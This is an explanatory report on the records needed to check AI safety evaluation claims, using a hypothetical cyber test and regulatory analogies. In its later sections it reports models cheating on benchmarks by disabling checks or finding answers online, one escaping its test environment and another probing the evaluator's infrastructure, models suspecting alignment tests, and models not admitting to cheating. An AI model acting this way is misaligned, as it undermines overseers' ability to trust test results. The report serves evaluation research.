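# What counts as the raw evidence behind an AI safety evaluation claim

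## How an evaluation run becomes a published safety claim

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors meant to prevent misuse. Developers usually run these tests before a release and publish the results in a system card, a report released with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers seven areas, from help with chemical and biological weapons to performance on office work. For any single test, though, an outside reader usually gets a score and about a paragraph on the method.

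An evaluation claim is a statement about a model's capability, behaviour or safeguards that rests on test results. A reviewer is anyone outside the testing team, such as a regulator, auditor or independent evaluator, who tries to check such a claim. The reviewer starts from the published sentence and has to work back to what happened in the test.

In a hypothetical example, a developer wants to know whether its new model could carry out cyberattacks on its own. It assembles 100 tasks, in each of which the model must find and exploit a flaw in a small computer system to reach a secret string. The model attempts every task five times, producing 500 logs. A grading program counts 60 of the 500 attempts as successes. The developer had decided beforehand that a success rate of 20% or more would call for extra safeguards, and it publishes the result in its system card as "12%, below our 20% threshold".

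### The steps of a run

An evaluation run begins with a worry that somebody has to turn into tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, describes this step in *Best Practice*, its guide for outside evaluators. Evaluators first define the "measurement construct", the specific capability that the test should measure, and then pick test items. The invented developer's construct is "can carry out cyberattacks", and its 100 tasks are a sample of that capability. Any part of it that no task covers goes untested. The Network also warns that automatic grading leads evaluators to favour tasks a machine can easily score. A set like this one would probably leave out talking an employee into revealing a password, because that is much harder to score than breaking into a test server.

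The evaluators next choose which version of the model to test. Training keeps changing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and developers save copies called checkpoints along the way. Anthropic calls them snapshots, and during training it also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 blocks more requests in biology and cybersecurity, so the two could score very differently on the same cyber test. Anthropic therefore specifies in its card which of them it evaluated in each section, and that results come from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted. The invented sentence doesn't specify whether the 12% came from the released version, an earlier checkpoint, or a version that refused many of the tasks.

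The team then fixes the sampling settings, which control how the model generates its output. A language model writes in small units of text called tokens, and the temperature setting controls how random its choice of each token is. A token limit caps the length of the output, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how much the model reasons before answering. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, more reasoning effort generally improves performance but costs more. It also reports that outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider batches requests, so evaluators repeat each task. A score from one group of settings doesn't show how the model would have done with others.

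Two pieces of software surround the model during the test, and the field has no agreed names for them. The harness presents the tasks, queries the model, runs the grader and saves the logs. The scaffold lets the model act as an agent, working through a task over many steps. It consists of the prompts, the tools, the memory and the control loop that feeds the result of each action back to the model. In the invented run, the scaffold gives the model a command line and returns the output of every command. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the first an "evaluation harness" and the second an "agent harness" or scaffold. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" alone to mean the scaffold. Here "harness" always means the software that runs the test.

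A score reflects the model and the scaffold together. According to OpenAI, a model may finish a long task with a scaffold that preserves the state of the work and retries failed actions, but never complete it with a simpler one. Reporting the result as "the model scored 12%" leaves out the scaffold.

Each attempt produces a log, also called a transcript, which contains the inputs, outputs, tool calls, errors and scores, along with the model's written reasoning if the developer records it. The log is more detailed than anything produced later in the process, but it doesn't capture everything that happened. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the final state of the test environment. In its example, a booking agent ends by announcing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, the invented model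 might write that it has broken into a server when it has not. The log's contents also depend on the harness. Inspect, the test software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), writes a log for every evaluation. By default, it keeps the raw exchange with the model provider only for the first few calls per model and for errors, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*.

A grader then turns each attempt into a score. The grader can be a program, a person, or a second language model, called a judge model. Anthropic describes the trade-offs between them. Programs are fast and reproducible but may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Judge models can handle open-ended answers, but their verdicts can differ from one run to the next and need calibration against human graders, who are slow and expensive. The invented developer uses a program that checks whether the model submitted the hidden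 string. The program reduces an attempt that may have run to hundreds of commands to a one or a zero. A failed attempt scores zero whether the model lacked the skill, refused the task, ran out of tokens or lost its connection to the test machine.

The last step is to average the results. With 60 successes in 500 attempts, the headline score, the single figure that the developer reports, is 12%. This score doesn't show how the successes were distributed across the tasks. The model may have solved 12 tasks on all five attempts and the other 88 never, or it may have solved 60 different tasks once each. Evaluators also have a measure called pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. Pass@5 is 12% in the first case and 60% in the second, which is three times the developer's threshold. An attacker who can try again would care about pass@k, which nobody can calculate from the headline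 score alone.

### From a score to a sentence

A system card adds judgement to the test scores. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 condenses the company's cyber tests into a few sentences, which state that the model matches or beats two earlier models on every cyber evaluation in the card and that Anthropic sees no sign that it can develop novel offensive capabilities. A reader could check the first claim against the scores. The second is an inference from them, and a reviewer would want to know which tests could have produced such a sign.

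A score that reaches a developer's threshold range does not always settle the verdict either. Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 could run a simulated influence campaign, and the score fell within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to be informative at this level and because the targets were simulated people. It published these reasons, and they may be good ones, but they concern the quality of the test, so a reader who has not seen the test cannot weigh them.

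OpenAI sorts evaluation claims into three kinds: that a model can or cannot do something when testers try hard to draw it out, that safeguards resist a certain kind of attack, and that one model does better than another under equal conditions. It recommends that a report specify which kind of claim the test supports, the exact system tested, the budget of tokens, time and attempts, the methods used to draw out the capability, and the checks for errors, as far as security and confidentiality allow. The invented sentence includes none of these details. The 12% may largely measure refusals if the safeguards were on during the run, whereas with them off it is evidence of what the model can do, but only with the tools and budget it had. The 20% threshold makes sense for only one of these readings, and the sentence is consistent with both.

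### Who might recheck a result, and why

Companies do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran the majority of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house and brought in external evaluators for some. Government institutes such as UK AISI and research organisations such as METR and Apollo Research also test models, often before release. Their access varies a lot. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that outside researchers often share a single connection to the model with other testers and hit its usage cap before they can run large tests. OpenAI named four outside organisations as "embedded assessors" in November 2026, but in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one researcher described their access as very narrow.

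Files alone may not be enough for these reviewers. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets no further than an auditor with none, and that auditors most need access to people. This is a fair argument against handing over records in bulk, but a weaker one against using records at all, since an employee's memory is a poor substitute for the log in explaining why attempt 317 failed.

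Results from dangerous-capability tests need rechecking because a low score helps the developer by clearing the way to release, whereas on an ordinary benchmark the developer wants a high score. The idea of tying release to test results goes back at least to 2023. In Asterisk's *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview about early testing, the evaluator proposed that developers scale up models stronger than GPT-4 only if tests had placed them below a danger threshold or the developer could offer another argument for their safety. High capability can also lead to tighter restrictions after release. Because Fable 5.1 was stronger at cyber tasks, Anthropic set its filters with a wider safety margin, and it accepts that they will block some harmless requests from customers.

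Evaluation results can be biased without anyone cheating. Errors that lower a score are common, and Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the usual cause is a broken task. A team that hopes for a high score will look for the fault, but a team whose low score has just cleared a release has less reason to, so the faulty tasks stay in the average. Developers do publish unwelcome results. In the Fable and Mythos card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and reported that Mythos 5.1 had got far enough out of a test environment to read files outside it. These disclosures are some evidence of good faith, but they give a reviewer no way to find broken tasks that lowered a reassuring score.

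Errors can also inflate a figure, and review can lower it substantially. OpenAI cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, which estimated how long a task, measured in human working time, the model could complete. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the successes and disqualified those in which the model had exploited a flaw in the test. Depending on what the developer provides, a reviewer might rescore the saved outputs, rerun the same test, or test the model with a stronger setup.

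### What a run leaves behind

A run produces many more files than the published sentence suggests. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the reference page for Inspect's log format, gives a good idea of them field by field. Inspect has its own vocabulary: the whole test is a "task", a single item is a "sample", and a repeat is an "epoch". The 500 logs of the invented run would sit as 500 sample records inside one large file. With the task files and the code beside it, the developer's folder would look roughly like this:

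| Files | Contents in the invented run |
|---|---|
| Task set | 100 task descriptions, the hidden strings, set-up scripts and definitions of the test machines |
| Run settings | Model name, sampling settings, five attempts per task, limits on tokens, turns, time and cost |
| Code | Harness, scaffold and grader, with the exact code version, a flag for uncommitted changes and the versions of installed packages |
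| Logs | 500 records with messages, tool calls, errors, token use, times and any limit that cut the attempt short |
| Item-level data | 500 rows, each with a task, an attempt number and a score |
| Averages | 100 per-task results and the headline score of 12% |
| Change history | Scores that somebody edited after the run, with the old value, author and reason, and settings that somebody altered during it |
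| Other runs | Logs from debugging, tuning, failed and cancelled runs on the same tasks |

If a judge model had done the grading, the folder should also hold the judge's own logs, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep. The Network also wants every log labeled with the purpose of the run. Without that label, a reviewer who finds several runs in the folder may be unable to tell which one produced the 12%, or whether another run of the same test produced 25%. The log gives the model's name, but the folder does not include the checkpoint, because the weights stay with the developer.

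## What makes evidence "raw", and what rechecking means

The folder from the invented cyber test contains more files than a reviewer could read, and some of them are irrelevant to the 12%. Drug regulators faced the same problem with paper records, and two of their definitions are a starting point.

### Two definitions from drug testing

*Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2022), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, defines "raw data" for the laboratory and animal studies that companies use to support the safety of drugs, food additives and other products. The term covers worksheets, records, memoranda and notes, or exact copies of them, that result from the study's original observations and activities and are "necessary for the reconstruction and evaluation of the ...". A word-for-word transcript can replace the original if someone has dated it and signed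 to confirm its accuracy. The rules date from 1978, and eCFR's *Title 21* (2026), the government's online edition, still included them in June 2026.

According to *What Exactly Are Raw Data?*, a trade article in *Spectroscopy*, laboratories tend to remember the observations and forget the activities. In an AI evaluation, a model's output is an observation, while a note that an engineer restarted a crashed test machine partway through records an activity. The note can matter just as much to a reviewer who wants to know why a block of attempts failed.

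Rulings by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) show how the conditions work in practice. According to FDA's *Questions and Answers* (1981), the card on an animal's cage is not raw data if it carries only details such as the animal's number and the study dates. Once someone writes an observation on a card, the laboratory must save all the cards. In FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987), the agency refused to accept computer copies of handwritten data as raw because the people who type them in commonly don't know the conditions under which a colleague collected the data and may not understand the notes. The agency counted a laboratory's master schedule of studies as raw data. It excluded a pathologist's working notes, even though they record original observations, because the laboratory has to keep the tissue slides, which a second pathologist can read again to check the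 signed report.

For clinical trials, the usual reference is E6, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies. Its second revision, in the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline for good clinical practice E6(R2)*, defines "source data" in nearly the same way as the US rule, as information in original records or certified copies that is necessary to reconstruct and evaluate the trial. The third revision, in the agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), separates whether a record is original from whether it is needed. It defines "source records" as original documents or data, or certified copies, with the relevant metadata. A version of the old condition now defines "essential records", which together allow people to evaluate how a trial was run and whether its results are reliable.

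The US rule concerns the *report* of a study, whereas the second revision of E6 concerns the *trial*. If a developer ran its cyber test three times and published the lowest score, it could supply every file behind that score, and a reviewer could reconstruct the report perfectly. But to evaluate the report, the reviewer would also have to know about the other two runs. By the logic of FDA's ruling on the master schedule, a list of all runs is part of the raw record.

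### A definition for AI evaluations

Raw evidence is the set of original records and materials that a reviewer needs to reconstruct and assess a reported result. A verified exact copy counts as an original. Including materials makes this definition broader than the US one, which treats specimens such as tissue separately from raw data. In an AI evaluation, the tasks, test machines and checkpoint are comparable to specimens because a reviewer may have to examine them again.

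Need is the harder condition to apply. An item is needed if, without it, the reviewer could not check every step from the test to the claim. The headline score and the 100 per-task averages are not needed, since anyone can recompute them from the 500 individual scores. The individual scores are worth having even though the grading program should reproduce them from the logs, because the reviewer can compare the two sets. If the stored score for attempt 317 is 0 and the submitted program now returns 1, either the program has changed since the run or somebody has altered the score.

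A judge model's verdicts are a clearer case, because they may differ if the judge is run again. The US National Academies, in *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), recommended that researchers share the outputs of any step that involves chance and can't be reproduced exactly. The same advice applies to everything the tested model wrote, because its outputs are more like observations than calculations that anyone can repeat.

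### Regrading, rerunning and re-elicitation

"Rechecking" can mean three different jobs. They require different evidence and find different errors.

| Check | What the reviewer needs | Errors it can find | Errors it cannot find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrading: scoring and averaging the saved outputs again | Logs, grader, answer key, rules for exclusions and averages | Wrong sums, valid answers marked wrong, altered scores | Faults that spoiled the outputs themselves, runs missing from the folder |
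| Rerunning: generating new outputs from the same model with the same setup | Access to the checkpoint, tasks, harness, scaffold, settings, computing budget | Lucky or unlucky draws, invented results, one-off technical failures | Faults that the setup repeats every time |
| Re-elicitation: testing the same model with a different and perhaps stronger setup | Access to the checkpoint, and freedom to change prompts, tools, budget or training | Underestimated capability, attacks on safeguards that were too weak | Whether a still stronger setup exists |

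Regrading needs the fewest resources of these checks and is the easiest to interpret. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models, and separated analyses that regraded stored outputs from those that generated new ones. Regrading holds the outputs fixed, so any change in the score must come from the change in grading. Changing the rule that extracts an answer from the model's text moved one model's score by 79.7 percentage points, though the median shift among the affected models was only 1.3 points. A reviewer who sees only the headline score can't tell whether a different extraction rule would change it a lot or a little.

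The same audit found a fault that regrading could not repair. One benchmark's code made models stop writing at the first line break. Qwen3.6 starts with its reasoning, so it reached a line break before giving any answer, and its outputs were empty. Regrading an empty output still gives zero, and rerunning the same code produces another empty output. When Berriche and colleagues changed the setup so that the model could finish, its score rose by 85.9 points. Anyone who had opened the logs would have seen the empty outputs at once, which is a good reason to read logs as well as rescore them.

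Outputs and code may still not be enough for regrading. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight model variants by how consistently they performed one task, then examined the ranking in the same way. Several of its results depended on undocumented choices, such as how long to wait before classing a slow model as unavailable. Such choices can change a headline score even when every output stays the same, so a reviewer needs them in writing. Other studies withhold the outputs. The files published with *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) let readers verify its counts and metrics but leave out the raw prompts and responses, so readers can't grade the responses themselves.

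Outputs vary between runs, so the reviewer has to decide how close a rerun must come to the reported result. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) proposes setting margins beforehand, such as two standard deviations around the reported average. The right margin depends on the item-level data. If the invented model solved the same 12 tasks every time, its behaviour on each task looks nearly fixed, so a rerun should score close to 12%, and a score of 16% would need an explanation.

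Now suppose that each attempt had an independent 12% chance of success. The standard deviation of a score from 500 attempts would be √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500), or about 1.5 percentage points, and the standard deviation of the difference between two such scores would be √2 times as large, or about 2.1 points. A rerun could score anywhere from 8% to 16% and be within two standard deviations of the original, so the same 16% would be unremarkable.

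Agreement between two runs is weaker support for a result than it seems because, as the National Academies point out, an undetected error in the code can produce the same wrong result when someone runs the code again. For example, if a server never starts in 20 of the invented tasks, both runs will fail all 20.

Re-elicitation can refute a claim that a model's score stays below a threshold, but it can't prove the claim. If a better scaffold lifts the invented model to 30%, the claim that it stays below 20% is false. If the better scaffold makes no difference, the claim has more support, but a third scaffold might still refute it. OpenAI cites a UK AISI cyber test in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound.

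However hard evaluators try, failing to get a model to do something does not by itself prove that the model can't do it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out the assumptions needed to draw that conclusion. Evaluators must have thought of all the relevant threats, a model that fails the test tasks must also be unable to do the dangerous thing itself, and the evaluators must have drawn out the model's full capability. Re-elicitation helps check only the last assumption. Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluators might be able to justify that assumption for misuse by people, since testers can use fine-tuning and models without safety training, which the public cannot. They saw no way at the time to justify it for a model acting on its own, which might deliberately underperform.

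Scientists usually sort checks into reproducibility and replicability. The National Academies call a result reproducible if the same data, code and conditions give consistent results, and replicable if separate studies of the same question, each with its own data, agree. Regrading tests reproducibility, with the saved outputs as the data. Rerunning has features of both, since it keeps the tasks and code but collects new outputs. Re-elicitation is closest to replication because it tries to answer the same question in a different way. For a claim about what a model can do, a higher score on the second attempt replaces the lower one if the successes are genuine, and the difference does not count as a failure to replicate.

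### Why the claim decides what is raw

The records a reviewer needs depend on what the developer has claimed. OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim, each requiring different evidence. A capability claim needs a description of the setup and reasons to think the setup is a fair stand-in for the capability. A safeguard claim needs the exact configuration of the safeguards and the attack strategy. A comparison between models needs shared tasks, scoring and budgets, so its raw evidence includes the other model's logs. A reviewer wouldn't need those logs if the developer claimed only that the new model scored 12%.

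How serious an error is also depends on the claim. In a capability test, a broken task makes a dangerous model look safer. In a comparison between two models, it lowers both scores equally and leaves their order unchanged. In a safeguard test, it can make a successful attack look blocked, because the model agreed to help but could not finish the broken task.

OpenAI explicitly leaves unresolved a fourth kind of claim, propensity claims, which concern what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. They cover most questions about misalignment. One of OpenAI's examples shows why these claims need different records. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 questions in a setting where the model understood that high scores might block its deployment or lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 answered almost everything correctly, so the scores gave little sign of deliberate underperformance.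 Apollo also read the reasoning traces and, in 52% of these samples, found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control samples. The answers are enough to show that GPT-5.5 can answer the questions, but a reviewer checking a claim that it would not underperform on purpose also needs the traces, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual.

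If the definition of raw evidence depends on the claim, a developer could narrow its claim after the test to exclude inconvenient records. Vague claims are also a problem, because nobody can list the evidence they need. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies do not generally make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. The best remedy is probably to settle the claim and the list of records before the run. E6 already does something similar for clinical trials. Under the European Medicines Agency's current text, the trial protocol identifies in advance which data entered directly into the study's forms will count as the source record.

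Even a perfect record of a test doesn't settle whether the test supports the claim. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests treating safety evaluations like any other experiment and asking what the testers measured and which claims that supports. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* gives the example of a system that solves Mathematical Olympiad problems. Correct solutions don't establish that the system has expert-level mathematical reasoning, which also requires abilities the problems don't test.

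### Five hard cases

Developers sometimes give outsiders a summary of a model's reasoning in place of the full trace. The summary is not raw evidence of the reasoning, because E6 requires a certified copy to contain the same information as the original. FDA's objection to retyped data also applies, since the person or model that writes the summary may miss the importance of a passing remark. The loss matters more for some claims than others. A reviewer can establish whether the invented model submitted the hidden strings without seeing the trace, but could hardly judge whether it failed on purpose without it.

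An expert's grade without notes is easier to defend. Suppose a biologist marks 50 model answers out of ten and writes down nothing else. By FDA's reasoning about pathologists, the signed marks should be enough as long as the answers are kept, because a second biologist can mark them again. This comparison slightly favors the biologist, since pathologists have established diagnostic criteria, whereas two biologists may disagree about what makes an answer dangerous. The developer should therefore keep the marking guide, and brief reasons for the marks would help explain any disagreement. If the expert graded a live conversation that nobody recorded, the expert's notes are the only original observations and therefore count as raw evidence.

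A trial of whether AI helps novices measures both the people and the model. The US laboratory rule excludes studies on human subjects, so E6 is the better guide. Its essential records include the signed protocol, the list that assigned participants to groups, and the documentation of any corrections to the data. An AI trial would need these along with each participant's results and conversations with the model. The conversations alone would show what advice people received, but not whether they would have done equally well without it. Rerunning the trial requires new participants, because the old ones are no longer novices, so some of the difference between the two results will come from differences between the participants.

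A score does not become raw evidence just because the log behind it is gone. *CausalVerify* (2026), a study of how well language models carry out causal analyses, was released with a single command that recomputes the paper's numbers from the lowest-level records. But three counts from an audit exist only in a summary, and readers can't check them because nobody archived the worksheet they came from.

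A reviewer can at least calculate how much a gap in the logs could change the score. Suppose the invented developer has lost 39 of its 440 logs of failed attempts. If all 39 of those attempts had actually succeeded, the score would be 99 out of 500, or 19.8%, which is still under the threshold, but with one more lost log it could reach 20%.

Retiring a model rules out some checks but not others. *CausalVerify* saved its models' outputs because the providers' model names are aliases, and the same name would not return the same text later. Saved outputs can still be regraded. Rerunning and re-elicitation depend on whether the developer has only withdrawn the model from sale or has deleted the checkpoint. If the checkpoint is gone, the 500 logs can still show what the model did, but nobody can find out what it would have done with a better scaffold. Deletion therefore limits checks on a capability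 claim more than checks on a comparison that rests on both models' saved outputs.

### Is access evidence?

By September 2026, leading AI companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how anyone can ensure that the results are useful. Aswad's *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026) similarly asks whether Anthropic's arrangements would create meaningful oversight.

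The distinction in the Brookings title fits the definition of raw evidence well. Access lets an evaluator look at things. If the evaluator spends six weeks inside a company and reports that nothing seemed alarming, outsiders gain a second opinion, perhaps a valuable one. But they still can't regrade anything, and they now have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer. E6 makes the same distinction by defining "direct access" as permission to examine, analyse and verify records, so the permission is worth little if the records are poor.

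The strongest reply is that evaluators without deep access never see the important evidence. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), also from September, argues that tests on the final checkpoint could not have caught recent incidents, including one involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because the incidents arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo concludes that evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo Research (2026) had already argued in May that a deceptive model able to recognise tests could behave well in them and differently afterwards, which weakens any evidence based only on its behaviour.

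The argument is sound, although Apollo has a stake in the answer because it was taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. A complete folder from the invented cyber test would contain nothing about what the model did on the company's own servers three months earlier. Someone inside the company has to discover that such records exist before a reviewer can ask for them. Access is therefore a means of obtaining evidence, and the Brookings distinction still holds.

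In an FDA data audit, as the agency describes it, an inspector goes into the laboratory and checks the final report against the raw data. The inspector only notes and verifies observations. The inspection report includes exhibits from the studies, and separate review units at headquarters make the scientific judgements. An embedded evaluator at an AI company could work the same way, bringing out exhibits for people who will never have access themselves.

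## Model outputs and full logs

If an inspector could take only one piece of evidence from the invented developer, it should probably be the full logs. A list of the 500 final answers, 60 of which match the hidden strings, would let a reviewer recompute the developer's 12% figure. But the list wouldn't show why the other 440 attempts failed, or whether the model got the 60 correct strings by breaking into the test machines or by finding them somewhere else.

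Final answers show more of what a model did in some tests than in others. When a model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, the letter is a large part of what happened. But an agent may run hundreds of commands before it submits anything, and the submission shows very little about them.

### What a full log contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the model receives before it acts, including the task, the rules, the tools and any standing instructions. They come from the task set, the scaffold and sometimes the model's provider, so the full input can be hard to reconstruct exactly.

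The execution is the loop in which the model writes a message, calls a tool and reads the result, until it submits an answer or hits a limit. A log of this loop can contain text that was no longer in the model's context. In a study of its own cyber tests, UK AISI used a scaffold that fed earlier messages back to the model at each step but left out its earlier reasoning. A reviewer who didn't know this might wonder why the model repeatedly failed to follow its earlier plans.

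The outputs are the final submission and the grading. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, marking guide and decision, because errors can come from the grader itself. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) also count metadata such as times, token use and error codes as part of the log.

| Part of the log | Example from the invented run | What a reviewer can't tell without it |
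|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Task text, rules on internet use, list of tools | Whether the model broke a rule or never received it |
| Reasoning trace | A remark that the task resembles a published puzzle | What the model wrote about the task or the test before acting |
| Tool calls | Every command and web search | How the model got the hidden string |
| Environment state | Files and server replies after each command | Whether an attack worked or the model only reported that it did |
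| Errors and limits | A missing program, a timeout, an exhausted token budget | Whether the model failed or the test did |
| Grader's record | The submitted string, the score, any explanation from a judge model | Whether the score fits what the model did |

Parts of a log that seem unimportant can turn out to matter. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests. Researchers discovered only later that its error messages showed a file path containing the word "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being tested. Anyone who had deleted the error messages to save space would have lost this evidence.

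### What final answers conceal

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of public logs and compared their findings with reports from evaluators such as METR and UK AISI. They sort the problems into three threats to a test's credibility. A score may misstate the model's capability because the model found the answers online or lacked a tool it needed. A correctly measured capability may not carry over to real use. In one METR study they cite, software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code fixes that had passed an automatic test. Finally, an agent may score well while behaving dangerously in ways the score doesn't show, such as charging customers more than double the right amount.

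Kirgis and colleagues use τ-Bench Airline as their worked example. It has 50 tasks in which a model acts as an airline's customer service agent and a second model plays the customer. The agent has to look up bookings, change them and follow a written policy. The researchers tested 13 models and scored them by pass^5, the chance that all five attempts at a task succeed. This is much stricter than pass@5, which needs only one success.

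The researchers first looked at tasks that nearly every model failed and tasks on which the more capable models did worse, since both patterns suggest a fault in the task. They then gave two judge models the instructions, the log, the submission and the expected answer, but not the score, and asked whether the attempt deserved to pass. Finally, the researchers checked all 50 tasks by hand and found faults in 25. Nine tasks conflicted with the airline's own policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

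The average pass^5 was 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks and 20.8% on all 50, so it must have been 1.6% on the 25 faulty ones. Because the models almost never passed the faulty tasks consistently, dropping them was bound to nearly double the score. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the original test had missed about half of the models' capability, but the figures support only a weaker claim, since we don't know how the models would have done on repaired versions of the faulty tasks. The 20.8% is still a poor measure of capability. Final answers alone would not have shown that the tasks were faulty, because 25 faulty tasks that every model fails look the same as 25 very hard ones.

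Kirgis and colleagues also used the logs to count how often the agent gave in on 13 of the sound tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to be talked into breaking the policy, although the two models had similar pass^5 scores.

When the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous capability, it is more worrying to discover that the model barely tried. UK AISI studied 6,390 logs from nine models, each of which attempted 71 cyber tasks ten times. The team first noticed refusals while reading a sample of failed attempts. A chart of log lengths then showed that about 30% of one model's logs were around 800 messages long. In these logs, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". The model typically submitted these refusals through the tool for submitting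 answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. UK AISI decided it could not comment on whether the model could solve tasks it had not attempted.

The same fault would change how a reader should interpret the invented 12%. If the model had refused in 150 of its 500 attempts, the 60 successes would come from 350 real attempts, a success rate of 17%. That is still below the 20% threshold, but not by much, and nobody would know how the model would have done on the other 150 if it had tried.

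Refusals were the most obvious problem, but other models in the study gave up partway, asked the user for help or announced that nobody could solve the task. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the team had set reasoning effort to high. UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a short summary of the work, adds that two models called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, despite instructions to call one every time. All of this lowers scores, and readers can't tell from a pass rate whether a model failed for one of these reasons or because it lacked the skill.

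Kirgis and colleagues doubt that even careful test designers can foresee everything an agent will do over a long task, though they agree that better tests would in principle make reading the logs unnecessary. UK AISI's experience with the refusing model supports their doubt, because a better set of tasks would have produced the same refusals.

### Cheating

Reading the logs can also show that a recorded success shouldn't count. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, searched its old logs for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results, define cheating as solving a task through a gap between what the task should measure and how it works in practice. They distinguish between finding the solution somewhere the model shouldn't and fooling the grader.

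| Benchmark | What the models did | Logs with a success due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, puzzles from hacking competitions | Searched the internet for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, bugs in real software | Looked up or installed a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off checks so that the code would pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, known security flaws (internal version) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

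The figures are lower bounds, because the search can miss cases. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the search. Three judge models read each log together with its score, a list of known tricks for that benchmark and information about the intended solution. Each rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and the percentages count only logs with an average rating of at least 5. Including the intended solution was a good idea, because without it a judge may fail to flag an improper route into a server.

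Each figure is a share of all logs, and most logs in a hard test are failures, so cheating in a small share of logs can account for a large share of the successes. In the invented run, the largest figure, 4.8%, would be 24 of the 500 logs. If 24 of the 60 successes were cheats, cheating would have produced 40% of the successes, and the real score would be 36 out of 500, or 7.2%.

Whether those 24 successes should count is debatable. An attacker who crashes a server has still done damage, and Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that "a win is a win". They answer that a test has to predict what a model would do elsewhere, and that a trick may stop working once the setup changes. This is convincing for an answer key left on the test machine, which no real target would have, but less convincing for a web search, which real attackers use all the time. A developer could reasonably count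 successes that relied on web searches if it disclosed doing so, but a reviewer can find these cases only in the logs.

More recent models try to cheat fairly often. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, found attempts by every model it examined. It covered five models with 475 runs each, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which would be about 67 runs. The models searched for solutions online, attacked systems that weren't the target and probed the test software for answers. These are attempts, so they aren't comparable with CAISI's counts of successful cheats. UK AISI also reviews logs by hand for its published capability results and, as far as it knows, no undetected cheat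 has inflated them.

One model in the July report received a task that a configuration error had made impossible. It kept looking for a workaround and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into UK AISI's own test infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The final score would have been zero, the same as for any other failed attempt.

A model's own account of what it did can't replace the log. When UK AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious, they didn't consistently admit to cheating. They described it as wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules.

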